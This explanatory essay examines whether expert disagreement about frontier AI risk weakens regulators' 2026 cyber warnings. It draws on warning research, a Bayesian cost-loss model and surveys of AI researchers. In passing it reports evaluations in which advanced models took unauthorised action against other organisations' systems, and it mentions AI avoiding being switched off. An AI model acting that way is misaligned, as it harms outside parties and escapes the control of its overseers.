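# Disagreement about frontier AI risk and whether regulators' warnings are believed and acted on

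## Frontier AI warnings and what counts as acting on them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the set changes as developers release stronger ones. General-purpose models can do many kinds of work, from drafting letters to writing software. During 2026 central banks, financial supervisors and cyber agencies published many messages about frontier models. Most concerned the danger that the newest models can find flaws in software, and write programs that exploit them, faster than many organisations can repair the flaws. People who know the technology well disagree publicly about how dangerous it is and which danger matters most.

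An authority that issues a warning amid this disagreement wants people to believe the warning and act on it. It is hard to establish how much the disagreement hinders this, partly because "acting on" a warning can mean several things.

### Who sends the messages, and with what power

The word "regulator" stands here for any public authority that warns or guides others about AI risk. That is broader than ordinary usage, because several of the most active senders cannot compel anyone to do anything. A safety communication is what such a body sends out about a risk and what to do about it. It can take four forms:

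- A formal warning puts a danger on record under a specific legal power, as in the ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) on cyber risks from frontier models.
- Voluntary guidance offers advice that readers are free to ignore, as in NCSC's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre wrote for senior leaders and network defenders.
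- A supervisory letter goes from a supervisor to the firms it oversees and can carry a deadline: Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, wrote for the European Central Bank (ECB) to the chief executives of large banks and wanted an action plan by 31 October.
- A public announcement informs whoever happens to read it, as in ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), a press release about a rise in the board's rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe".

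Of the bodies issuing these warnings, only the ECB directly supervises those it warns and can make them comply. The ESRB, which monitors threats to the EU financial system as a whole, works through other authorities and wants them to reflect its concerns in their supervision. In the *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026), the three European Supervisory Authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, describe their role as coordination and refer to actions that firms "may" take. The Financial Stability Board monitors risks globally for the G20 governments, and its chair has no power to make financial institutions or technology providers act. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that he wrote to G20 finance ministers and called on both groups to prepare for simultaneous disruption across many firms.

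A warning's formal power is a poor guide to how much pressure its readers feel, though. In November 2026, UK financial regulators opened a consultation on draft guidance on cyber resilience. Shepherd (2026), in *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*, summarised its advice to banks and insurers as taking responsibility for cyber security at board level. The draft contains no new rules, but the law firm A&O Shearman, in *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), expects it to shape how supervisors judge, after an attack, whether a senior manager took reasonable steps. That same month, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, wrote a framework for its examiners on banks' use of AI and disclaimed any new requirements. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* still advises banks to consider reviewing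 their controls and vendor contracts. A bank's lawyer reads "should" from a supervisor as close to an instruction, whereas a shopkeeper has no such reason to read a cyber agency's advice that way.

### Five stages of uptake

Uptake is the whole process in which an audience receives a warning, understands it, believes it, sees that it applies to them, and acts on it. These stages come from research on disasters. Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, reviewed more than 200 studies of warning systems and of how people respond to warnings, and described the same stages with slightly different labels.

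1. Receive. The message arrives and the person notices it. People miss warnings because they are out of range of the siren, or because they have stopped paying attention to the channel.
2. Understand. The person attaches a meaning to the message, which may differ from the sender's. Some people take a 50% probability as a certainty and others take it as unlikely.
3. Believe. The person accepts that the danger is real and the contents accurate.
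4. See it as applying to oneself. Someone can believe every word of a flood warning and still think the flood will stop at the next street.
5. Act. A decision is not enough, since a family that has resolved to evacuate may stay behind to look for a missing pet.

Mileti and Sorensen also include confirming, which runs alongside all the other stages. People who hear a warning look for a second source, and what they find affects what they understand, believe and decide. Expert disagreement probably influences responses to frontier AI warnings mostly through confirming, because anyone who checks a warning online can easily find a well-qualified person who rejects it. People do not all go through the stages in the same order, and they can respond without going through every one.

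*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes in more detail what happens between believing a warning and acting on it. In the model, people who have received and understood a warning form perceptions of the threat, of the protective actions open to them, and of the other parties involved, such as authorities, news media and employers. They then ask whether the threat is real, whether they need to protect themselves, what they can do, which option is best, and whether they must act now. If they can't answer one of these questions, they look for more information, sometimes until it is too late. Circumstances can still prevent them from doing what they intend, as when a household has no car.

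How people perceive a threat may not predict whether they act on a warning. *Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness* describes telephone surveys of people living near petrochemical plants, 400 in each of four years between 1995 and 2012. Residents' views of the protective actions and of what others expected predicted whether they intended to shelter indoors, but their views of the threat did not. The surveys covered one community and measured intention rather than behaviour, so they are thin support for a general rule. Still, they give reason to doubt that more alarming messages will automatically produce more action.

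Most of this research concerns households facing a physical danger that is hours or days away. Frontier AI warnings go mainly to organisations, which have months to respond and cannot see or hear the danger in the meantime. The closer analogy is the long-term precautions that Lindell and Perry also cover, such as bolting a house to its foundations in earthquake country. A forecaster may be able to offer only a 67% chance of a damaging earthquake within 30 years. Without a date to act by, people tend to monitor the situation passively until disaster strikes, rather than take precautions.

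Some frontier AI messages are better designed than others to avoid this. PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings*, a guide from a disaster-prevention website, lists five elements: source, hazard, location, guidance and time. The ECB's letter has a counterpart for each, including a date. The ESRB's formal warning describes the hazard at length, but gives its timing as the "short-to-medium term" and directs most of its guidance to other authorities.

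Suppose that 80% of the people who reach each of the five stages continue past it. About 33% would then finally act (0.8 multiplied by itself five times). If expert disagreement cut belief from 80% to 60% and changed nothing else, that share would fall by only about eight points, to 25%. The percentages are invented, and real people skip stages, but the example shows that uptake can be low even when no single stage is going badly wrong.

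Acting on a warning also has to mean taking the recommended action, because people can react strongly and do something else. Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, write that during the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, more than ten times as many people evacuated as officials had advised to leave, and 83% of the evacuees gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason. Conflicting messages went along with more action in that case, but most of it was not what officials had recommended.

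### One small firm

A hypothetical payroll bureau in Belfast has nine employees and an outside IT contractor. The UK government has sent business leaders an open letter about AI-driven cyberattacks, and the technology trade association techUK has passed on its contents in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. The bureau's owner is not a techUK member and never sees the warning, so she drops out at the first stage without having formed any view of AI.

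Suppose instead that a client forwards her the NI Cyber Security Centre's plain-language page *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*. She takes "frontier AI" to mean chatbots, concludes that the worry is about staff pasting client records into them, and bans the practice. The ban may be sensible, but it doesn't protect her systems from criminals who use AI to break in.

If she does grasp the point, she may look for confirmation, find one professor who calls the danger hype and another who fears human extinction, and decide that nobody knows. Or she may believe the warning but think it is meant for banks and that no one would attack a firm of nine people, even though her files hold the bank details of every employee at every client.

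Even an owner who gets past all of that may still not act. The government recommends that she obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate, and use a free service called Early Warning. The Northern Ireland centre also recommends a tested plan for responding to an attack. Her contractor has no free days until spring and no one has set a deadline, so she puts the work off. Some official advice would help her even less. New Zealand's NCSC suggests that senior leaders talk to their cyber security team, but she has no team. Its companion piece, *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities*, is for network defenders, and she isn't one. The problem isn't limited to very small firms. The ESRB sees a similar gap among financial institutions, where some defence costs are the same for firms of any size and less well-resourced firms have limited access to specialists.

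### Three disagreements that people run together

The two professors contradicted each other, but neither had addressed whether criminals will use AI to break into payroll systems. Phrases like "experts disagree about AI risk" can describe at least three situations.

One is expert disagreement, in which people with relevant knowledge differ over how likely or severe a risk is, or over which risk matters most. The ESRB expects frontier models to help attackers more than defenders in the short to medium term, with the defensive benefits arriving gradually over the next few years. A security researcher could accept all the ESRB's facts about what the models can do but expect defenders to catch up sooner, in which case the two would disagree about the same danger.

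A gap between experts and the public can exist even when the experts all agree. Citizens may be more or less worried than specialists, or may distrust whoever is speaking. Such gaps are not always due to ignorance. Mileti and Sorensen point out that behaviour an expert observer calls irrational usually makes sense to the person doing it, who knows their own circumstances better.

People also confuse the different risks of AI. AI could make cyberattacks cheaper or put people out of work. Its developers could lose control of it, meaning that it acts against their intentions and they cannot stop it. Some researchers also fear that it could cause human extinction. These claims need different evidence, and a person can consistently accept one and reject the rest. The ESRB defines "Frontier AI Models" as advanced general-purpose models "capable of materially affecting offensive or defensive cyber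 operations", a definition that does not concern jobs or extinction. Doubting that AI will cause extinction is therefore not a reason to dismiss the ESRB's warning. Similarly, if AI researchers give very different odds of human extinction, that alone is no evidence that they disagree about whether banks should repair software faster.

The categories overlap in borderline cases. Martin notes that the Financial Stability Board's letter followed cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute in which advanced models took unauthorised action against other organisations' systems. Those events can fairly count as cyber incidents to a bank supervisor and as small examples of loss of control to a researcher who worries about it.

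### Belief without action, and action without belief

Suppose the payroll bureau's biggest client makes Cyber Essentials a condition of renewing its contract. The owner finds another contractor and gets the certificate within weeks. She still thinks the AI threat is hype, but she has complied, meaning she has done what someone required of her.

In Lindell and Perry's model, a source with enough power can get compliance without explaining anything. They add that rewards and punishments work only under continuing surveillance, which authorities can rarely keep up over households. Authorities can keep it up over large banks. The ECB has standing supervisory teams that will discuss each bank's plan and monitor its progress, so a board that privately doubts the warning still has a strong reason to deliver a plan on time. It may not then spend money as a board that believed the warning would.

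Compliance work can even take time away from protecting banks. AFME, a trade body for banks in Europe, took the frontier AI threat seriously and for that reason urged the ECB to delay on-site inspections and cancel a routine questionnaire. It argued that such exercises use up the time of the specialists who have to fix the vulnerabilities.

A citizen may believe a warning but be able to do little about it, so her inaction doesn't show whether she believed it. She might read the ESRB's press release, believe all of it, and reach Lindell and Perry's question about what can be done. The advice is for supervisors and financial firms. She cannot repair her bank's servers, though she could tighten the security of her own accounts. If the warning were about loss of control or extinction, she could do little beyond voting or writing to a politician.

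An action plan that arrives on time is evidence of compliance and a survey answer is evidence of belief, so a researcher can't use one to measure the other. A firm may also take the right action for reasons unrelated to the warning. According to techUK, the UK government recommends the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones, so a firm with a Cyber Essentials certificate may have earned it before hearing of frontier AI. To attribute the action to the warning, a researcher would need to know what the firm was doing beforehand, or what similar firms did without the warning.

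## How expert disagreement could weaken a warning

People may act on a warning they doubt or ignore one they believe, so a model of how expert disagreement affects a warning has to treat belief and action separately. The two-part model below is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

### From warning to belief

Take a firm that puts the chance of a severe AI-enabled attack on its systems this year at 2%. Its regulator then issues a warning. How far the firm should change its mind depends on the warning's likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

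posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the firm's odds of danger before the warning, here 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. Suppose the firm thinks the regulator would warn in 80% of dangerous cases and 20% of safe ones. The likelihood ratio is then 80/20 = 4, so the warning raises the odds to about 0.082 and the firm's belief that the case is dangerous from 2% to about 7.5%.

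Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 firms in this position, 20 are in danger and 980 are not. The regulator would warn 16 of the 20 and 196 of the 980, so 16 of the 212 warned firms, or 7.5%, are in danger.

Suppose the firm reads that several well-known researchers think the danger is exaggerated, and suspects that the regulator heard from only one camp of experts. It decides that such a regulator would also warn in 60% of safe cases. The ratio falls to 80/60 = 1.33, and the firm's belief rises only to about 2.6%. The firm still thinks the regulator is just as good at spotting real danger, but the warning has lost most of its force because the firm thinks it would probably have received one even if there were no danger.

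Disagreement can also weaken a warning more directly, if the firm treats a sceptic's statement as evidence. Suppose a sceptic would dismiss the danger in 90% of safe cases and 50% of dangerous ones. Hearing her dismiss it multiplies the odds of danger by 50/90, or 0.56. For a firm that trusted the regulator, this lowers the estimated probability of danger from 7.5% to about 4.3%. But if she would dismiss any AI danger, real or not, the ratio is 1 and the firm should ignore her. A dispute about a different risk, such as extinction, matters here only if it shows something about how the regulator picks its advisers.

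### From belief to action

The second part of the model is a rule that meteorologists have used since the 1920s to calculate the value of a forecast. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds the cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent.

Suppose an attack would cost a firm £1 million and a £50,000 precaution would fully prevent the loss, giving a cost-loss ratio of 5%. If the firm believes the chance of an attack is 7.5%, its expected loss without the precaution is £75,000, so the precaution is worth buying, but if it believes the chance is 2.6%, the expected loss is about £26,000 and the precaution isn't worth buying.

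| Cost of precaution | Cost-loss ratio | No warning yet (2%) | Warning doubted (2.6%) | Warning trusted (7.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 1% | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| £50,000 | 5% | Does not act | Does not act | Acts |
| £200,000 | 20% | Does not act | Does not act | Does not act |

Disagreement changes what the firm does only when its cost-loss ratio lies between the two beliefs, here 2.6% and 7.5%. A firm with a ratio of 1% already had reason to act before the warning, so it may need a reminder but not persuasion. A trusted warning can persuade firms with ratios between 2% and 7.5%, while a doubted one can persuade only those between 2% and 2.6%. On these numbers, disagreement removes nearly nine tenths of the range in which the warning could have persuaded a firm to act.

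The range depends on the firm's initial estimate. A firm that started at 10% would end at about 31% if it trusted the warning and 13% if it doubted it, and would buy the £50,000 precaution either way.

The decision also depends on how well the precaution works. If it would only halve the chance of the loss, the firm would have to believe the loss was at least 10% likely to justify spending £50,000, and even the trusted warning doesn't raise its belief that far. Experts who agree about the danger can therefore still delay action by disagreeing about the remedy.

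Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. They price an hour's work by six villagers at $60 and three lost sheep at $600, so the villagers should respond whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 10%, even though as many as nine cries in ten could then be false. In the fable, the villagers give up after two or three false cries. The firm is in a similar position, since 196 of every 212 warnings are false alarms even when they come from the trusted regulator. Anyone looking back on several quiet years could easily conclude that the regulator exaggerates, and would find sceptical experts who agree.

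A regulator would probably gain little credibility benefit from warning less often about AI-enabled attacks. In Roulston and Smith's model, compliance falls as false alarms become more common. In their simplest version, where every forecast probability is equally common, a forecaster whose audience can take a cheap precaution does best by waiting to warn until the danger is about 58% likely, far above the cost-loss ratio. The gain from waiting shrinks to under 5% of expected costs when confident forecasts are rare and the audience is very intolerant of false alarms. AI-enabled attacks are probably closer to that second situation, and a regulator that waited until it was 58% sure would hardly ever warn.

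### Why ten experts can count for less than two

The firm's suspicion about one camp of experts is reasonable, because experts who rely on the same source can all make the same mistake. If ten researchers each test an AI model themselves, one researcher's mistake will probably not affect the others' results. But if all ten have only read the developer's report on a faulty test, the firm learns no more by asking all of them than by asking one.

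Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled where the dependence comes from, and found that the correlation among the pieces of information experts rely on is central. Broomell and Budescu also give Clemen and Winkler's formula for the equivalent number of independent experts:

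n = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

J is the number of experts and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the experts all make the same ones. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent experts. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) makes explicit that a group of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent experts, so at 0.6 even a thousand experts are equivalent to fewer than 1.7.

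Correlations that high are not unusual. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. For economic models, the correlations range from 0.82 to 0.96. But these are correlations between forecasts, which can be high because the forecasters are all accurate. The formula requires the correlation between their errors, which may be lower.

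If a second regulator, as good as the first and fully independent of it, also warned the firm, the firm's belief would rise from 7.5% to about 25%, enough to justify even the £200,000 precaution. If the second regulator had only repeated the first one's warning, the firm's belief should stay at 7.5%. Simultaneous warnings about frontier AI from several authorities are therefore weaker evidence than they seem if they all rely on the same few evaluations of the same few models.

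The same discount should apply to sceptics. Ten who repeat one argument should count as about one, so counting the experts on each side is a poor way to weigh a dispute. Broomell and Budescu also report an older result by Hogarth, that an extra expert adds more to a group if including them lowers the average correlation within it. A regulator would probably strengthen its warning more by showing that known sceptics had endorsed it than by adding another five worried researchers.

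Audiences may not make any of these adjustments. In the experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion when the agreement behind it rested on a single primary source as when it came from several independent ones.

### When disagreement makes people more worried

Disagreement can also make people take a risk more seriously. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, argue that when experts debate in public, people become less sure of the facts and more doubtful that anyone understands the hazard, and they find officials less credible. If people already fear the risk, this is likely to make them more concerned. In a table of news events and the conclusions people may draw from them, the paper pairs a scientific dispute with the conclusion that the experts do not understand the hazard. People who believe that could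 easily come to think that nobody is in control.

In the model, a firm that reacts this way trusts the regulator less but starts from a higher estimate of its own. If the disagreement raised the firm's starting estimate from 2% to 4%, the warning would raise it further to about 5.3%, despite the firm's doubts, and the firm would buy the £50,000 precaution after all. A starting estimate of about 5.8% would fully offset the loss of trust. Kasperson and colleagues proposed a framework for others to test, so their paper supports the possibility of this effect but does not indicate its size.

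A firm can become more cautious without being alarmed, just by averaging experts' estimates. Imagine that nine experts put the chance of an attack at 1% and the tenth puts it at 50%. The typical expert is unworried, but the average is 5.9%, and a firm that gave all ten equal weight would act at a cost-loss ratio of 5%. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) reports that American insurers said they would charge 25% to 30% more when advisers gave them an uncertain probability than when both said 1%. Averaging may explain part of this increase. When the advisers conflicted, their estimates were 0.5% and 2%, and the plain average of 1.25% would alone justify charging 25% more.

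### Predictions

If the model is roughly right, several things should show up in evidence about real warnings.

- Disagreement should matter most for voluntary measures that are expensive enough to need a good reason but not so expensive that no believable warning would justify them. Replacing old software ahead of schedule might be one for many firms.
- It should matter least for cheap measures. A firm that can sign up for a free alert service in ten minutes has little reason to settle the scientific dispute first.
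- It should also matter little for compulsory measures, because a penalty adds to the cost of doing nothing. The firm that believes 2.6% is about £24,000 short of finding the £50,000 precaution worthwhile, and an expected penalty larger than that would close the gap without changing its mind about AI.
- Surveys of belief should show a larger effect than records of behaviour, since many people whose belief falls will be on the same side of their cost-loss ratio as before.
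- The same dispute should have different effects on different audiences. It should do most to discourage people whose minds are not made up, and may increase worry among those who were afraid already.

Some results would count against the model, in which people weigh probability against cost. One would be that disagreement reduced the uptake of free measures as much as that of expensive ones. People might then have stopped paying attention to the subject, so that the warning failed before they reached the stage of believing it or not. Another would be that disagreement made no difference even to expensive voluntary measures. In that case, either disagreement does not lower belief much or firms choose their precautions for other reasons, such as the demands of insurers and clients.

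### Where the model is weakest

People depart from Bayes' rule in partly predictable ways. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) had 500 people guess which of two decks a computer had picked, after seeing a card drawn from it. Participants read too much into weak evidence and too little into strong evidence, with the switch at cards that pointed to the right deck 64% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The firm would therefore underreact to the trusted warning, which has a ratio of 4, and overreact to the doubted one, which has a ratio of 1.33. Under the paper's fitted curve, its belief would be about 5.9% if it trusted the warning and 2.8% if it doubted it, compared with 7.5% and 2.6% under Bayes' rule. The gap between the two beliefs would narrow from about five percentage points to three, but the firm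 would still buy the £50,000 precaution only if it trusted the warning.

That calculation extrapolates far beyond the experiment, whose participants started from even odds and knew exactly how informative each card was. A firm has to guess how often its regulator warns needlessly, and in a dispute between experts, they disagree about that rate.

The guess will also depend on who is making it. Kasperson and colleagues suggest that once social or political groups take up a risk, their members interpret later news in light of the group's position and may hold to that position despite conflicting information. One person might give a warning a ratio of 4 and another a ratio of 1. Someone convinced that the regulator exaggerates to gain power could even give it a ratio below 1 and come away less worried than before. The model can represent all three people, but it can't predict which of them a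 given warning will reach. It also treats each decision as separate, but Roulston and Smith point out that people's decisions to evacuate may depend on what their neighbours are doing. Firms probably watch their competitors in the same way.

The cost-loss rule has a further problem with human extinction. It suits decisions that people make repeatedly, like whether to grit a road, because the nights when grit is wasted average out against the nights when it prevents a crash. Extinction can happen only once, so there is nothing to average. The loss is also so large that the ratio of cost to loss is almost zero. If someone valued the loss at £1 quadrillion, a precaution costing £1 billion would be worth taking at any probability above one in a million. Estimates of 0.1% and 10% are both far above that threshold, so under the rule, experts' disagreement between them would not change what anyone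 should do.

Few people reason like that. Roulston and Smith note that people are often unwilling to protect themselves against improbable catastrophes at all. There are also reasonable objections to this reasoning, since any price on extinction is arbitrary and a precaution by one AI developer would not fully prevent the loss if its competitors did not take it too. For a risk of that size, the disagreements most likely to affect action are about whether a measure would work and who should bear its cost.

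## How far AI researchers and forecasters disagree about risk

The best-known results from surveys of AI researchers look hard to reconcile. In one survey, half of the researchers put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more. In another, about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry.

Such surveys measure disagreement among experts, which is only the first step toward a warning being ignored. They don't show whether a bank or a citizen has heard of the dispute, or trusts a regulator less because of it. Most of the questions are also about AI's long-run effects on humanity, whereas the warnings of 2026 were mostly about cyberattacks.

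### Asking for a probability

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. In 2023 it asked how likely they thought it was that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who saw that question gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures, so news reports citing 5% and 16% can both be describing the same answers.

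*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median was also 5% in 2016, when AI Impacts asked about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes. The median rose in the most recent survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which dates from December 2024 but came out in September 2026. The median answer to the general extinction question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

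The doubling of the median may reflect a small shift in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents switch from one to the other, and the mean rose by only about two points. The spread of answers is more informative. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, so about a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

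The field agrees on some things, so Hanania goes too far in concluding that it can't agree on anything. Portfolio reports that 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety. They split almost evenly on the speed of development, with 34% preferring a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The cost-loss rule would predict roughly this pattern. Safety research costs little compared with the possible loss, so it is worth funding whether the probability of that loss is 1% or 25%. Slowing a whole industry costs enough that the difference between those probabilities matters.

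Researchers can give extinction a high probability and still be optimistic overall. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 68% of researchers in the 2023 survey thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts wrote three versions of the 2023 extinction question and gave each researcher one at random, as Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One was general, one asked about humans' inability to control AI, and one was limited to the next 100 years. The last two are narrower cases of the first, so neither should get a higher answer, yet one of them had a median of 10% and the general version had 5%. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of researchers gave an answer of at least 10%. Two researchers with the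 same opinion could therefore appear to disagree because they had seen different questions.

The form of the answer may matter much more. Grace describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) that gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. Grace doubts that this undermines the 5% median, because she knows of only one case of the effect, and a researcher who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. This is a fair defence of the median, but Grace also accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. If so, the most sceptical researchers are further from the median than the published figures suggest.

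Researchers also have to decide what counts as "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace acknowledges that it is unclear how much of their probability is for literal extinction, and thinks it may be a small part. A headline that shortens the result to "risk of extinction" could therefore mislead.

Risk estimates can also change with the definition of disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see how the others reasoned, and answer again. They judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, a loss that a single severe hurricane can cause. This definition helps explain why the results seem far more alarming than anything in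 the AI Impacts surveys, since an expert could expect several such catastrophes and still think extinction almost impossible.

### Asking for a priority

The 3% figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of people who had published AI papers. The team ran the survey from University College London (UCL) between 20 June and 22 July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. People answered one question in their own words: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the answers into categories, and 3.4% fell under existential risk.

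This doesn't contradict a median of 5%, because AI Impacts asked how likely an outcome is and the UCL team asked which worry comes first. The share of researchers who name extinction as their greatest worry can't be worked out from the median probability they give it, or vice versa. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of mass unemployment at 60%, and all name unemployment as their greatest worry, the median for extinction is 5% and nobody names it. If three researchers are certain of extinction and the other 97 think it impossible, the median is zero and 3% name it.

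People who answer both kinds of question show the same pattern. The researchers who gave AI Impacts a median of 10% in 2024 also rated their concern about developments over the next 30 years. Portfolio reports that 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. The Delphi experts could each name three top concerns. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, drew only 26.8%.

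The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. They had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%), meaning whether AI follows human values and stays under human control, and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Adding these would bring the total to at most 8.4%, since a single answer could go into as many as three categories. Existential risk is a minority concern among AI researchers, as is every other concern on the list, including the largest, malicious use, at 10.6%.

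O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. Their own data make that doubtful, because 51% of the same respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, so respondents may have had different things in mind. Still, a respondent who worries most about fraud but also expects AGI doesn't obviously see AI as normal technology.

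The UCL team also compared researchers with the UK public, using a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. Only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers, but 36% of the public, thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives. The comparison is loose because the researchers worked in 92 countries, although the team found no substantial differences on major issues when it looked at UK-based researchers.

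The two groups' views on harms were much closer, and both most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. This finding is more relevant to the warnings of 2026 than any finding about extinction. It gives no reason to think that specialists dismiss AI-enabled crime as an uninformed worry, though it doesn't show that researchers accept the ESRB's view of how dangerous frontier models are to banks.

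### The argument over probability questions

O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open question partly because they object to asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that AI Impacts, which they describe as focused on existential risk, treated its respondents as having privileged knowledge of the future. In their view, asking for a probability reveals very little about how diverse or uncertain researchers' opinions are, and gives respondents no chance to describe the risk in other terms. Scientific American had earlier published similar complaints about the framing in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

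Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable and says people should treat them as rough estimates, but she argues that they are still useful. Many people had assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and she says thousands of researchers giving it a 5% chance disproves that, even if 5% is a bad forecast. She adds that a government deciding whether to speed up or restrain a technology already relies on a guess about the future, and that it should use the guesses of well-informed people rather than those of whoever happens to be involved in the decision.

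The AI Impacts answers do show a diversity of views, ranging from below 1% to 100%, but they show poorly how unsure each researcher is and cannot record the view that no number would be meaningful. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI causes extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put it at 60% to 80%, others called it low, and others said too little was known to estimate it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the best-known people to warn about AI, seems to hold two of these positions. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he calls a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but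 also says that nobody knows how to estimate it.

Even forecasting specialists can misreport what a number means. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report first presented this as a plain probability, and the institute corrected it after readers objected. The difference is large, because if every expert were sure that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, they would also be sure that most of the panel would not.

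### Whether sceptics know less about safety

Researchers could also disagree because some have never encountered the arguments about AI risk. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Participants rated how well they knew several AI safety terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Another was scalable oversight, ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people.

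Participants who knew AI safety terms were less sceptical of the risks. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Participants more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

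The cause could just as well run the other way, with people who are already worried choosing to study safety. Field's sample makes this hard to rule out. About 9% of respondents, ten people at most, were safety researchers, and most of them came from a safety fellowship that also funded the study. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. These averages imply a correlation of about −0.4 between being a safety researcher and holding that belief. If being a safety researcher also had a correlation of a little over 0.5 with knowing the term, these few people would account for the whole −0.23 correlation, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

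Field also ran a small experiment that could in principle separate the two explanations. Participants read one of four randomly assigned passages, three warning about advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI, and rated the same statements before and after reading it. Opinions hardly moved, and no effect was statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the arguments. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, and a few minutes with an excerpt is little time to learn the arguments.

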